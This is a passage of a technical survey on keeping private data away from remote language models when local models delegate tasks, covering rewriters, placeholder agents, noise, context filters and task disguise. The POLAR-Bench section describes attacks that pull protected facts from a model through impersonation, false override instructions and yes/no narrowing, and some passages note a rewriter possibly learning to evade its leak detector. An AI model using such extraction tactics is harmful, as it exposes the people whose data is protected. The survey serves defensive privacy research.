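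The results varied widely between local models:

| Local model | Quality before optimisation | Quality after | Items leaked before | Items leaked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.2% | 58.0% | 27.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.3% | 60.9% | 23.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 79.3% | 30.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 85.5% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 77.6% | 36.9% | 11.9% |
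| Mistral Small (22B) | 85.3% | 85.3% | 30.3% | 27.4% |

A larger local model did not necessarily leak less. Mistral Small, the largest, matched the best quality but leaked more than three times as many items as Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues found that it protected names better than nationalities or companies, and leaked more when the private details were not about the user, as when someone asks for a translation. This weakness would matter in a law office, where documents are mostly about other people.

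PAPILLON's headline result is the best of six on one test set of 237 queries. Its quality score has a sampling error of about 4 or 5 points either way, which is larger than the gap between that score and the unprotected remote model's.

Li and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with those of human raters, using 50 pairs of answers and five or seven raters for each pair. People agreed with the judge 70.8% of the time when it had rated the local model's answer worse than the original, and 65.4% of the time, counting ties as agreement, when it had rated the answer at least as good. The judge's verdicts are informative, but about a third of its favorable verdicts look too generous. Li and colleagues concluded from these figures that the metric is generally valid, which seems optimistic for a sample this small.

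All these models date from 2024, and better instructions alone have since improved the pipeline. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied a newer optimiser in which a language model reads the separate quality and leak scores for each attempt and revises the instructions to fix what went wrong. With Qwen3 8B, the combined score on PUPA rose from 80.8 to 91.9, while MIPRO v2 reached 81.6. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it rose from 78.6 to 94.5. However, the experiments used the same model in every role, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a weak local model would do when consulting a stronger remote one.

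### Deciding what the remote model needs

PUPA's list and most PII filters classify information as private by type, so they treat the peanut allergy in Huang and colleagues' example the same way in every request. Removing all health information takes out a fact needed to answer the snack question (over-removal), while letting it through sends the allergy along with the request for a file-renaming script, where it isn't needed (over-disclosure).

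One of these errors can be much more common than the other. When Huang and colleagues ran Presidio on general requests, 89.6% of its outputs still contained a sensitive detail that the task didn't need, but Presidio kept 96% of the details that the task did need. It mainly over-disclosed, because an allergy or a money worry isn't the kind of identifier it detects.

How much a rewriter can remove also depends on the model that will answer. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured this with a search that started with every private detail deleted, or at least made vaguer, unless the answer failed without it. The search then restored details, starting with the least revealing versions, until the answer was good enough. In open-ended requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details, compared with only 19.3% for a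 model with half a billion parameters. This is encouraging for delegation, because the stronger remote model can work with fewer private details.

The search can't protect a live request, though, because it compares each answer with the answer to the original text, which the remote model must see first. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked models to predict in one step which details to remove. Even frontier models mostly disclosed more than necessary. For example, they tended to replace "New York" with "a city in the U.S." when they could have deleted it without harming the answer. A small local rewriter has the same problem, since it must predict which details a much stronger model doesn't need.

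### *Need to Know*: training on necessity

Huang and colleagues tried to teach a local model this judgment. Each request in their benchmark, DelegateCI-Bench, comes with a list of essential spans, which are pieces of text the remote model needs, and a list of non-essential spans, which are sensitive but irrelevant to the task. The benchmark has 3,167 samples, 2,217 of them general and 950 medical.

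Most of the general samples are synthetic. A program picks a task, such as giving personal advice, and lists which facts are essential and which are not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes a natural message containing all of them. GPT-4o sorts the facts again from the message without seeing the lists, and Huang and colleagues keep the sample only if the two versions largely agree. They also include 345 real WildChat queries. For the medical samples, they took exam questions and had GPT-4o add personal details irrelevant to the diagnosis.

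This method gives clean labels, but some of its rules are crude. For translation, summarising and writing code, the program treats every sensitive fact as inessential. That works for the file-renaming script, but a lawyer who wants a summary of the client's interview needs the sensitive facts in it.

The rewriter itself is a version of Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters. For each training request it writes eight versions, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If a detector finds any non-essential span in a rewrite, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

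R = ρ^α · min(1, e^(1 − ℓ/ℓ*)).

Here ρ is the share of essential spans that the rewrite keeps and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The second factor is a length penalty, in which ℓ is the rewrite's length and ℓ* is the length of a reference rewrite by a more advanced model. Without this penalty, the rewriter could raise its score by padding the text with harmless material that matches essential spans. The detector counts a span as present if all its main words appear in the rewrite or if the span and the rewrite are close enough in meaning.

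Suppose α is ½ and a request has four essential details. A rewrite of the right length scores 0.5 if it keeps one of them and 1 if it keeps all four. A rewrite that kept all four but was twice the reference length would score 0.37. If it also mentioned the client's divorce, which wasn't needed for the task, it would score −1.

Because α is below 1, the first details count for more than the last. Adding the first of the four is worthwhile if the risk of triggering the leak detector is below 33%, while for the fourth the limit is about 7%. The reward therefore encourages the rewriter to include the gist of a request and to be cautious about adding the remaining details.

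### How heavily to punish a leak

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy-R1* that rewriting a whole query breaks the links between its sentences and removes facts the task needs. Their system instead keeps the user's wording and splits the query into sentences. A small trained network sends each sentence to either the local model or the remote model, and the local model then combines the results. The training reward is 1 for a good answer, minus a penalty of five times the square of the leak rate.

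The next table compares the penalties for a request with five private items. The penalties for PAPILLON and Privacy-R1 are scaled so that a good answer is worth 1. For *Need to Know*, the penalty is the loss compared with a perfect rewrite.

| Items leaked | Li and colleagues | Hui and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

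Huang and colleagues' flat penalty makes sense if any one item could identify the client. But once a rewrite has leaked one item, hiding the other four doesn't reduce the penalty. The squared penalty is light for small leaks and heaviest for large ones. When Hui and colleagues replaced it with a penalty proportional to the leak rate, the share of medical test cases in which more than 80% of the items leaked rose from 1.1% to 16.2%.

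This result is a little surprising because, if the multiplier stayed at five, the proportional penalty was at least as large as the squared one at every leak rate. The likely explanation is that the squared penalty pushes the system harder away from the worst leaks during training. Going from five leaked items to four saves 1.8 points under the squared penalty but only 1 under the proportional one.

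All three penalties apply to one request at a time. *PrivMeSA* describes a reward that covers the whole transcript of a hospital consultation. The resulting system was 6.6 points more accurate than PAPILLON in that setting.

### Results of *Need to Know*

On 1,600 held-out samples, the trained rewriter leaked at least one non-essential detail in 8.0% of general requests and 4.2% of medical ones. Per item, the rates were 2.2% and 1.5%. PAPILLON's 7.5% is also a per-item rate, so it is not comparable with the per-request figures.

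The detector behind these figures works the same way as the one in the training reward, so the rewriter may partly have learned to avoid detection. A language model that also counted what a reader could infer by combining several clues found some kind of leak in 68.4% of the rewrites.

Huang and colleagues retrained the rewriter without parts of the reward to see what each part did. Without the privacy term, the rewriter mostly copied its input, and the leak rate on general requests rose from 8.0% to 49.7%. Without the retention term, it wrote almost nothing. Leaks fell to 3.3%, but the share of essential details kept in medical requests dropped from 71.0% to 29.9%. PAPILLON can also over-disclose. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, an optimisation that left leakage out of the score raised the leak rate with Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 35.8%, as measured by a newer judge.

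The medical results are less favourable to the trained rewriter than the headline rate suggests. Presidio beat it on both measures, leaking in only 1.8% of medical requests and keeping 95.3% of the essential details. This is probably because GPT-4o mostly added identifiers that Presidio is built to recognise. Real patients' irrelevant disclosures may be harder to spot, but a hospital could reasonably run an ordinary PII filter as well as a rewriter.

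### Lost details and invented details

Even with the full reward, the trained rewriter kept only 59.8% of the essential details in general requests. The rest were missing or too vague for the detector to recognise. The final answers still matched or beat GPT-4o's answers to the original requests in 89.5% to 95.3% of cases, depending on the local model, under the same lenient two-order test. Some of the missing details were probably less essential than labelled, and the local model could restore others from the original request.

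Losing detail does more harm in a medical or legal question. Huang and colleagues give the typical example of a precise dose that becomes "a medication". The remote model can still write a fluent answer about medication in general, so the user may not notice that it never received the dose. In the contract brief, rewriting could replace the exact wording on which the defence depends with "a clause on late delivery".

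A rewrite can also change the task. One PUPA user wanted a better-worded version of an email that recommended collecting a colleague's equipment by Uber as the cheapest and quickest method. PAPILLON's prompt creator turned this into a request for cost-effective ways to ship sensitive electronics. The remote model returned general advice on carriers, packaging and insurance. The final email recommended a specialised carrier such as FedEx or UPS, which reversed the user's advice. This example received a leak rate of zero and a quality score of zero.

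The aggregator had the original email and could have ignored the remote advice, so the last step doesn't reliably correct errors caused by a bad rewrite. Rewording an email is also a poor task to delegate this way, because the remote model can't improve sentences it hasn't seen. A gate could keep such requests local, where even a small model should handle them fairly well.

The opposite failure is adding details that were not in the original request. In one medical sample, a young child suddenly turns pale and stops running, then recovers after half an hour. In the trained rewriter's version, the child is "playing with a pet Chihuahua", although the original question doesn't mention a dog. Huang and colleagues found that 7.2% of all rewrites introduced sensitive details that the original did not support. The rate was 6.6% for their own rewriter and 9.2% for PAPILLON, so training on necessity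 reduced the problem only slightly.

An invented detail doesn't count as a leak, because it isn't on the list of the user's secrets, but it can still do harm. Because of such a detail, a doctor who asks about a pale child could get an answer about dog allergies. The provider might also store a false statement about a patient or client. A false claim that a client admitted fault could do more damage than a leaked name.

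Huang and colleagues suggest that future rewriters need explicit constraints against inventing details. In a simple version, the local side would compare each specific detail in the rewrite with the original and delete anything unsupported before sending it. This check seems easier than deciding what is essential, because it doesn't require guessing what the remote model needs. But it can't restore details the rewriter left out, and a small local model may also make mistakes in the comparison. If the request is short, the lawyer could read the rewrite before it is sent and would probably notice the invented Chihuahua.

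## Agents that plan remotely and act locally

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools such as search engines, databases and calculators. It may send dozens of outgoing messages, while a rewriter has only one to clean. Suppose the lawyer asks an agent to check whether the supplier delivered late, work out the damages and update the brief. The agent searches the client's email, opens invoices and does sums, and any of these steps can turn up private facts that were not in the lawyer's request. If a remote model plans the work, it needs some information about each result to choose the next step.

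Small risks add up over the messages of a long task, as they do over the items in a single request. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, 2026) found that checking only an agent's final output substantially underestimates the privacy risk.

Tool calls can leak data even if the agent runs entirely on the user's device. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of a local agent that looks up the weather at the user's doctor's office and thereby sends the office's exact coordinates to an outside company. In the paper's preliminary tests of a smart-home agent, most tool calls disclosed personal or sensitive details in the request alone.

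### PAAC: planning with placeholders

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, designed an agent in which the remote model plans with placeholders and the device does everything that requires real values. In their example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent and wants to know what will be left. The task would run as follows:

1. The device replaces the two amounts with the placeholders BALANCE and RENT and stores the real values in a local table.
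2. The remote model reads the masked question and a list of tools, and returns the plan subtract(BALANCE, RENT).
3. The device puts the real values back, runs the subtraction and gets 234.
4. The local model, acting as a judge, checks the result and writes a short summary, such as "$234 remains after rent".
5. The device masks the summary, giving the new amount its own placeholder, and sends it to the remote model.
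6. If both models agree that the task is finished, the local model writes the answer using the real values. Otherwise the remote model plans another step, up to a limit of ten.

The summary keeps the local model's work manageable. Small models handle long histories poorly, so PAAC gives the local model only the original task and the current step, while the remote model keeps the masked history of the whole plan. Because of this split, both models have to agree before stopping, since the remote model can't check whether a tool returned something sensible and the local model can't check whether the plan has any steps left.

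### Who finds the values and who replaces them

Fixed patterns can find card numbers, but a user may also want to hide information that has no fixed format, such as the product a customer is returning. PAAC therefore lets the user write a privacy policy as a plain checklist, and a local language model with four billion parameters proposes which spans of text the policy covers. An ordinary program then makes the replacements, using a registry of every value and its placeholder, because small models often garble text when they copy it.

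The local model returns a list of value–placeholder pairs and a masked version of the text. The program reverses the masking and compares the result with the original. If they match exactly, it accepts all the pairs. Otherwise, it keeps only the pairs whose values occur in the original and does the replacement itself. It skips the model for tool results that arrive as labelled records, because a field named "phone" already shows what the value is.

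The program never removes entries from the registry, and it checks each new message against all of them. Once Alice's name is in the registry, the program will mask it in step eight even if the local model misses it. This also limits the damage if instructions planted in a tool result mislead the local model partway through the task.

However, the program can't replace a value that the local model never proposed. Yuan and colleagues express this as a lower bound. If a task contains N sensitive spans on average and the local model finds a share r of them, then

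expected number of leaked spans ≥ (1 − r) · N.

With 20 sensitive spans and 95% recall, at least one leaks on average, however good the replacement method is.

Yuan and colleagues accept some over-masking because, unlike under-masking, it is recoverable. If the program hides a harmless word, the device can restore it before running a tool, but if the program misses the client's name, the provider has it permanently. Over-masking can still be a nuisance because the registry never deletes anything, so a mistake lasts for the rest of the task. In one of their test runs, the user asked how many bird species appeared at once in a video, and the local model registered "bird", "camera" and "on" as numbers to hide. The agent still found the answer.

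### PAAC's accuracy and leakage

Yuan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash as the remote one. They tested PAAC on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline (50 tasks) and a shop (115 tasks), and on 20 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions. The leak rate here is the share of private items in the user's query that reached the remote model. Each row of the table adds to the protection in the row above.

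| What the policy protects | Airline: accuracy / items leaked | Retail: accuracy / items leaked | GAIA: accuracy / items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.7% / – | 89.8% / – | 58.3% / – |
| Internal records or uploaded files | 79.3% / – | 87.7% / – | 45.0% / – |
| Standard identifiers, such as names and dates | 64.7% / 5.6% | 69.3% / 5.6% | 23.3% / 20.2% |
| Prices and products (on GAIA, web addresses and search results) | 64.0% / 15.7% | 58.5% / 16.2% | 31.7% / 20.0% |

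On the airline tasks, accuracy falls by 20 points once the masking policy covers standard identifiers. Yuan and colleagues attribute this kind of disruption to business rules that tie the choice of action to particular values. If a refund depends on when the customer booked, for example, a placeholder such as DATE_1 is little help in deciding whether to grant it. Accuracy with these identifiers masked is still well above the 49.3% that the local model scored alone with nothing masked.

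The GAIA figures are much less certain because each task is worth five points. The table's results are for a remote model that plans one step at a time. When it planned several lines of work in parallel, GAIA accuracy under standard identifiers rose from 23.3% to 58.3%, but the leak rate also rose, to 29.3%.

These leak rates don't count private data that an agent finds through its tools, which is the risk that makes agents harder to protect than chatbots. Three language models listed the private items in each query, and a program searched for those items in the text sent to the remote model. A value that first appeared in a tool result was never on the list, so it could reach the remote model without counting as a leak. The second row has no leak rates because its private values are all in records or files, not in the query, so Yuan and colleagues treat its leakage as zero by definition.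 PAAC's leak rate of 5.6% therefore shows that it protects most of the private items the user typed, but it doesn't measure how well PAAC protects those the agent finds.

The delay from masking doesn't rule out everyday use. On an Apple M4 Pro computer, the local work for an airline task took 47 seconds, including about 30 seconds to mask the first message.

### What placeholders reveal and withhold

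The provider can see each placeholder's type. BALANCE and RENT reveal that Alice has a bank account and rents her home, and a placeholder called SETTLEMENT_FLOOR would reveal that the lawyer's client is willing to settle. Yuan and colleagues leave types unprotected because the remote model needs them to plan. Given only VALUE_1 and VALUE_2, it might subtract them in the wrong order.

The surrounding text can also reveal a hidden value. When Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to fill in the original values in masked transcripts, it recovered 0.7% of the numbers in school arithmetic problems and none of the names in puzzles about family relationships. This is good evidence that placeholders protect arbitrary values, but famous facts are easier to guess. One of their trivia questions masked the year 1943 but still mentioned the meeting where Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to invade the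 "soft underbelly" of the Axis. Masked details of a lawsuit that has been in the newspapers may be similarly easy to guess.

Hiding a name, like deleting it, stops the remote model from using what it learned in training about that place or firm. Yuan and colleagues give the example of travel planning, where the remote model can't recommend sights in CITY_1 without search and map tools. The lawyer would have the same trouble with STATE_1, because the remote model couldn't determine which state's contract law applied. A tool could look up the law, but the statute it returned might identify the state.

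PAAC hides values from the remote model but not from the tools. When the remote model plans a web search for a placeholder, the device puts the real value back, so the search company receives it. The company sees only that one call, which gives some protection, but the weather service in Shabista and colleagues' example would still get the coordinates of the doctor's office.

### Encryption and noise instead of placeholders

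A device can also replace private values with realistic substitutes. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025; NDSS 2026) uses one of two methods, depending on whether the value affects the answer. A credit card number rarely does, so Preempt encrypts it into another 16-digit number with a secret key. If the false number appears in the reply, the device uses the key to restore the true one.

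Ages and salaries usually do matter to the answer, so Preempt adds noise that keeps the substitute close to the original. It uses metric differential privacy, a relaxed version of local differential privacy in which the protection depends on the distance d between two inputs:

Pr[R(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[R(x′) = y].

If ε is 0.1 and d is the age difference in years, the ratio is at most 1.1 for people one year apart and about 20 for people thirty years apart. The provider can then tell a young person from an old one but learns little about the exact age.

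Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a 50-year-old who earns 500,000 a year and asks for a retirement plan. If the remote model receives an age of 53 and a salary of 480,000 instead, its advice should still be useful. If it receives only the placeholders AGE and SALARY, it would have to give a general formula or plan a calculation.

Noise causes errors when the task needs an exact result. Yuan and colleagues imagine a noisy version of Alice's question, with a balance of $1,500 and rent of $980. The remote model can do this subtraction without a tool, and it answers $520 instead of the correct $234. The device can turn 1,500 back into 1,234, but it has no entry for 520. A placeholder avoids the problem because the remote model can't subtract RENT from BALANCE without the numbers, so it has to call the tool.

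They also tested this on school arithmetic problems, using the same detector and remote model for both methods. Plain masks gave 86.0% accuracy, compared with 62% to 70% for noise, depending on ε. With noise, the system had to run every calculation twice to reach even that accuracy, once with noisy values and once with real ones. Without the second run, accuracy was at most about 3%.

Placeholders therefore seem better when a tool does the work, and noise when the remote model has to give advice based on a rough value. Neither works well for the settlement figure, because the remote model can't advise on a counter-offer without some idea of the client's limit, and even a rough idea would be valuable to the other side.

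Preempt has a stronger formal guarantee than PAAC. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define this guarantee using a game in which an attacker submits two prompts, receives the masked version of one and must guess which one it was. The prompts must match in everything the masking is allowed to reveal, including all text the system does not consider sensitive. The guarantee, like PRISM's, therefore covers only the values a detector has already found. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave to future work the secrets that a reader could infer from context.

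Encryption also lets a provider link messages, because a given key always turns the same card number into the same false number. The provider could therefore recognise a returning customer until the key changes. PAAC avoids this by starting a new registry for each task. However, Preempt preserved the quality of ordinary chat tasks very well. Answers that relied on retrieved documents were 100% accurate, and German translations were almost as good as translations of the original text.

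### Irrelevant context that local agents add

Masking a detail is unnecessary if the device never needed to send it. In *PrivScope*, Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026) study local agents that store the user's profile and the results of earlier tasks, and add some of this material to remote requests because it might help. When such an agent looks for a dentist, it may include the times of a client meeting it arranged last week. It may also include an insurance number, which the search doesn't need, or the exact home address when the neighbourhood would be enough.

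Their filter, PrivScope, runs on the device and has four stages:

1. It splits the outgoing request into separate facts and moves phone numbers, account numbers and payment details to a local table.
2. A local model decides which of the remaining facts the remote model needs. Facts from earlier tasks can go out only if the user refers to them, as in "the same dentist as last time". Facts that PrivScope can't trace to the request or to stored data always stay local.
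3. It makes the remaining facts less specific. For a location, the levels are region, city, neighbourhood and exact address, and trials on sample tasks have already shown which level is usually enough.
4. After the remote model returns a list of dentists, the device uses the real address, calendar and insurance details to choose among them.

Tracking where each fact came from is the most useful idea here. The lawyer's settlement figure may look relevant to a search for an expert witness in the same case, so a filter based only on topic might let it through. PrivScope would keep it local because it came from an earlier task and the lawyer didn't mention it.

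Seeam and colleagues tested the filter on 100 synthetic requests for medical appointments, with Llama 3.2 3B as the local model.

| Measure | No filter | PrivScope |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that revealed at least one sensitive fact | 96% | 88% |
| Sensitive facts revealed, average per task | 81.2% | 56.0% |
| Facts from the user's profile revealed | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| Private values that an attacking model recovered | 64.3% | 23.1% |
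| Usable answers from GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 82% |
| Usable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 84% |

The filter more than halves what an attacker can recover and lowers task success by only about five points, but 88% of tasks still leak some sensitive information. Some of this leakage is probably unavoidable, since finding a suitable clinic requires saying what kind of care the patient needs. Even so, more than half of the sensitive facts went out in their original form or an equally specific one, which is a lot for a system meant to send only what is necessary.

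Two figures from Seeam and colleagues are hard to reconcile. They report that 92% of filtered tasks revealed a fact from the profile or an earlier task, but that 88% revealed any sensitive fact. By their definitions, every task in the first group should also count in the second, so the second figure can't be smaller. With the filter, only 3.3% of the stored facts got out per task, compared with 9.5% without it.

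The usable answers sometimes differed from the answers to unfiltered requests. With GPT-4o-mini, the filtered requests produced only 54.1% of the clinics that the unfiltered ones did. Two unfiltered runs might also produce different lists, so the filter may not have caused the whole difference.

### Trusted models under questioning

PAAC and PrivScope both assume that the remote side is honest-but-curious. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the remote side deliberately requests private information. In each of its 7,852 synthetic samples, a trusted model has a document, a task and a privacy policy, and exchanges messages with another model that tries to obtain both the facts the task requires and the facts the policy forbids sharing. The samples cover ten fields, including medicine, law and recruitment.

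The benchmark combines five kinds of policy with five kinds of attack. The policies range from a list of forbidden fields to rules that conflict with the task, and include conditional rules, such as sharing a patient's medications only with a clinician. The attacker may ask for everything at once, pose as someone like an auditor, try to override the policy with false instructions, narrow a value down with yes/no questions, or approach it gradually over three to six turns. The privacy score is the share of protected facts the trusted model withholds, and the utility score is the share of necessary facts it provides.

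The best models withheld over 99% of the protected facts, but many of the smaller models that people might run on their own machines did much worse. SmolLM3-3B withheld only 46.3%. Larger models were not reliably better. Apertus withheld 65.7% with 8 billion parameters but 57.8% with 70 billion, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, had one of the five best combined scores. A firm choosing a local model should therefore test how well it withholds protected facts rather than judge it by size.

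A model can also get a high privacy score by saying too little. Llama 3.3 70B withheld about 98% of the protected facts but provided only 75% of the necessary ones. PrivacyChecker, an extra checking step, raised SmolLM3-3B's privacy score by 10 points with almost no change in utility. The largest gain was 27.5 points, for Ministral-3-3B, but Zheng and colleagues give that model's original score as 48.3% in one place and 62.0% in another.

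Yes/no questions and gradual questioning were the most damaging attacks. A plain yes or no contains nothing that PAAC's registry could mask or Perplexity's classifier could flag. If the provider knows that the client's lowest settlement is under $1,024,000, it can narrow the figure to a $1,000 range with ten truthful answers. The benchmark may understate this danger because it detects leaks by searching the conversation for the protected values, so it would miss a figure that the attacker had only narrowed down.

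This can happen even if the remote model isn't malicious. A planner may query whether the damages exceed the client's limit, and later whether they exceed half of it, simply to choose its next step. A check on each message would probably pass both answers, so the device has to track what it has already revealed. *PLANTWIN* describes a system in which the remote planner sees only an abstract graph of the user's files and tools, and a local gatekeeper limits total disclosure over the task.

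Such a limit shouldn't count every message equally. As Seeam and colleagues point out, an agent that sends a region, then the city and then the neighbourhood reveals little more than one that sends only the neighbourhood. Details about different things can reveal much more together, so the gatekeeper has to estimate their combined effect, which is much harder than counting them. If the limit is too low, a long but innocent task will use it up, and the local model will have to finish the work without help.

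## Hiding what the task is about

A request can reveal its purpose even when placeholders hide every name and number. In Wang and colleagues' example, a health authority must share scarce medical supplies after a sudden rise in infections, but its local model can't plan this reliably. It replaces the hospitals' names, priorities, stocks and demands with symbols, then asks a remote model how to allocate the supplies so that shortages do the least harm. A PII filter would find nothing to remove, but the remote model's provider might learn of the shortage before the public does.

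Other requests have the same weakness. A question about restructuring a small firm's debt suggests that the firm is short of cash, and one about rescheduling a production line may reveal a product launch. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe (2026) found that pattern matching and entity recognition, the methods behind most PII filters, are not enough to catch such contextual clues.

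Wang and colleagues divide the intent behind a task into its context and its operation. The context is the real-world setting, in this case a shortage of medical supplies at hospitals. The operation is the computation or decision the user wants, in this case sharing limited stock by priority. A user may need to hide either or both. If the outbreak is already public, for example, the authority may only want to conceal how it ranks its hospitals. The two are hard to separate, though, because mentioning hospitals, demands and limited stocks suggests an allocation problem even if the user never states one.

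### How PriCon disguises a task

In PriCon, Wang and colleagues' system, the local model sends the remote model a different task, whose solution it can translate back into a solution to the original. To hide only the context, the local model first restates the problem in neutral mathematical terms, so that hospitals become "demand groups" and supplies become "resource types". It then turns this into an unrelated problem of sharing GPUs, the chips that train AI models, among training jobs. The remote model returns a procedure or a program for solving that problem. The device changes the terms back using a table it never sends, fills in the real values and runs it.

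This leaves the operation visible, since allocating GPUs is still allocating a scarce resource. To hide the operation as well, PriCon turns the allocation into a search for the shortest route through a network with one layer per hospital. Each point in a layer records how many units the authority has handed out so far. Each link represents giving some number of units to the next hospital, and its length is the harm from that hospital's remaining shortage. The local model then rewrites this as a problem of routing messages between two gateways in a communication network.

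A small case shows why the answer can be translated back. Suppose hospital A needs three units, hospital B needs two, and there are only three in stock. Let the harm be the square of the number of missing units, counted double for A because it has priority. If x_A and x_B are the units each hospital receives, the authority wants to minimise

2(3 − x_A)² + (2 − x_B)², with x_A + x_B ≤ 3.

The table lists every way of using all the stock. Leaving units unused always costs more.

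| Units to A | Units to B | Route (running total handed out) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 → 3 → 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 → 2 → 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 → 1 → 3 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

The cheapest route is 0 → 2 → 3. The device subtracts each total from the next and gets two units for A and one for B. The remote model receives none of these numbers. It only provides the method for finding a cheapest route, which is to go through the layers in order, keep the cheapest way to reach each point, and trace back from the cheapest end point.

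By this stage, however, the local model has already done much of the difficult thinking. The key to the allocation problem is noticing that the hospitals can be handled one at a time with a running total, and the route-finding method is in any algorithms textbook. The same difficulty is clearer in Wang and colleagues' second example, which turns a logic puzzle about five people in a building into a menu-planning task. The planning board in the menu version leaves out every combination that breaks a rule. To remove those combinations, the device has to check the puzzle's clues itself, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

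The hospital example is also unusually convenient because it treats each type of supply separately. If ventilators were useless without oxygen, each point in the network would have to record both stocks. With five linked supplies and 100 units of each, a layer could have about 10.5 billion points.

Before PriCon sends anything, a local reviewer checks whether the text contains real values, whether a reader could guess the intent, and whether the device could translate the answer back. If a check fails, the local model rewrites the request. Follow-up questions go through the same review and stay within the cover story, so a device that can't carry out a step might request a simpler explanation of the routing procedure.

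PriCon also stores successful disguises and reuses them for tasks with a similar mathematical structure. On demanding tasks, this cut the number of consultation rounds to as little as about a fifth, although a poor match sometimes increased the amount of text processed. Reuse may also weaken privacy, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. If the authority sent the same GPU story every time infections rose, the provider could eventually link the story to the infections.

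### Results on 100 tasks

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on ten tasks from each of ten families, including budget allocation, Python coding and logic puzzles. They used three local models, with DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the remote model. The remote model also acted as the attacker, reading the whole transcript and guessing the context and the operation. The table shows how often its first guess was right and the average cost per task, with ranges across the three local models.

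| Method | Context guessed | Operation guessed | Rounds | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 94–98% | 95–99% | 1 | 0.49–0.65 |
| Sensitive values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 1 | 0.34–0.39 |
| 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 7.8–9.0 | 2.5–2.9 |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 35.9–39.8 | 11.4–12.7 |
| PriCon, hiding context only | 0% | 31–59% | 5.6–7.1 | 2.0 |
| PriCon, hiding both | 0% | 0% | 6.6–7.2 | 2.3–2.5 |

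Removing values made almost no difference to what the attacker could guess. Fully rewriting the request reduced both rates to zero but used about four to five times as many tokens as sending the original. Five decoys use roughly the same number of tokens as rewriting, and 20 decoys use about five times as many.

Most of the protection came from restating the task as neutral mathematics. When PriCon sent this version without a cover story, the attacker guessed the context only 1% to 3% of the time. Under context-only protection, adding the cover story made the operation easier to guess for two of the three local models, with the attacker's success rate rising from 48% to 59% for one and 56% for the other. A concrete story about GPUs may be easier to understand than an abstract problem about demand groups.

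Disguising only the operation and keeping the context worked nearly as well as hiding both, and the operation was guessed 2% to 3% of the time. The hospital setting may reveal the operation in some cases, but it rarely did on these tasks.

### Whether the attacker suspected a disguise

A rate of 0% is weaker evidence that the disguise works if the attacker didn't know that requests might be disguised. An attacker that believed the GPU story would answer "a data centre" and be wrong every time, even if the disguise was easy to see through. Wang and colleagues do not include the attacker's instructions or say whether they warned it.

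The decoy results suggest that the attacker was poorly informed. With five decoys, the provider sees six requests, one of which is real. An attacker that knew this could name the contexts of any five and be right 83% of the time. The attacker in the test also had five guesses, but it was right only 32% to 38% of the time. Strict marking doesn't explain this, because the same attacker was right 97% to 100% of the time with five guesses on original requests.

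The attacker in the test had only the transcript, but a real provider would also know who its customer is and could read about PriCon. If a public health authority suddenly asked for help allocating GPUs, the request would look odd, and a provider that suspected a disguise might well guess that the real task was about medical supplies.

The decoy figures are also inconsistent. In the main results, the attacker guessed both the context and the operation 3% to 4% of the time with 20 decoys. The results for the ten task families should average to the same figure, but they average 10% to 15%. PriCon's own figures are consistent, but the inconsistency in the decoy figures makes its advantage over decoys hard to measure precisely.

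### What the test says about usefulness

Every method in the test, including 20 decoys and full rewriting, solved 100% of the subtasks, so the scores can't show whether disguising a task makes the remote model's help worse. Harder tasks that the remote model sometimes failed even with the original request would have been more informative.

It is also unclear what counted as a correct solution. In the logic puzzle in Wang and colleagues' second example, the solver has to work out which pet the engineer keeps, but the six clues are compatible with all five pets. If the benchmark's other puzzles also have more than one possible answer, a perfect score doesn't mean much.

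The "local" models were not all local, either. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, runs on OpenAI's servers and was the untrusted model in PAPILLON's tests. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Its weights are free to download, but would take up about 142 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. A hospital group could buy a server for this, but a lawyer with a laptop would need a far smaller model. PAAC's local model has four billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a model of that size can turn an allocation problem into a routing problem without mistakes.

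### Tasks that resist disguise

PriCon can't help when the answer depends on the context. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the effects of a particular medication. If the local model replaces the drug with something else, the remote model won't answer about the right drug. They suggest looking up the answers to such questions in a local knowledge base. The lawyer has the same problem with most legal research, because a question about the law on late delivery has to mention late delivery. PriCon could disguise a calculation of damages, but the lawyer probably needs a frontier model more for other work.

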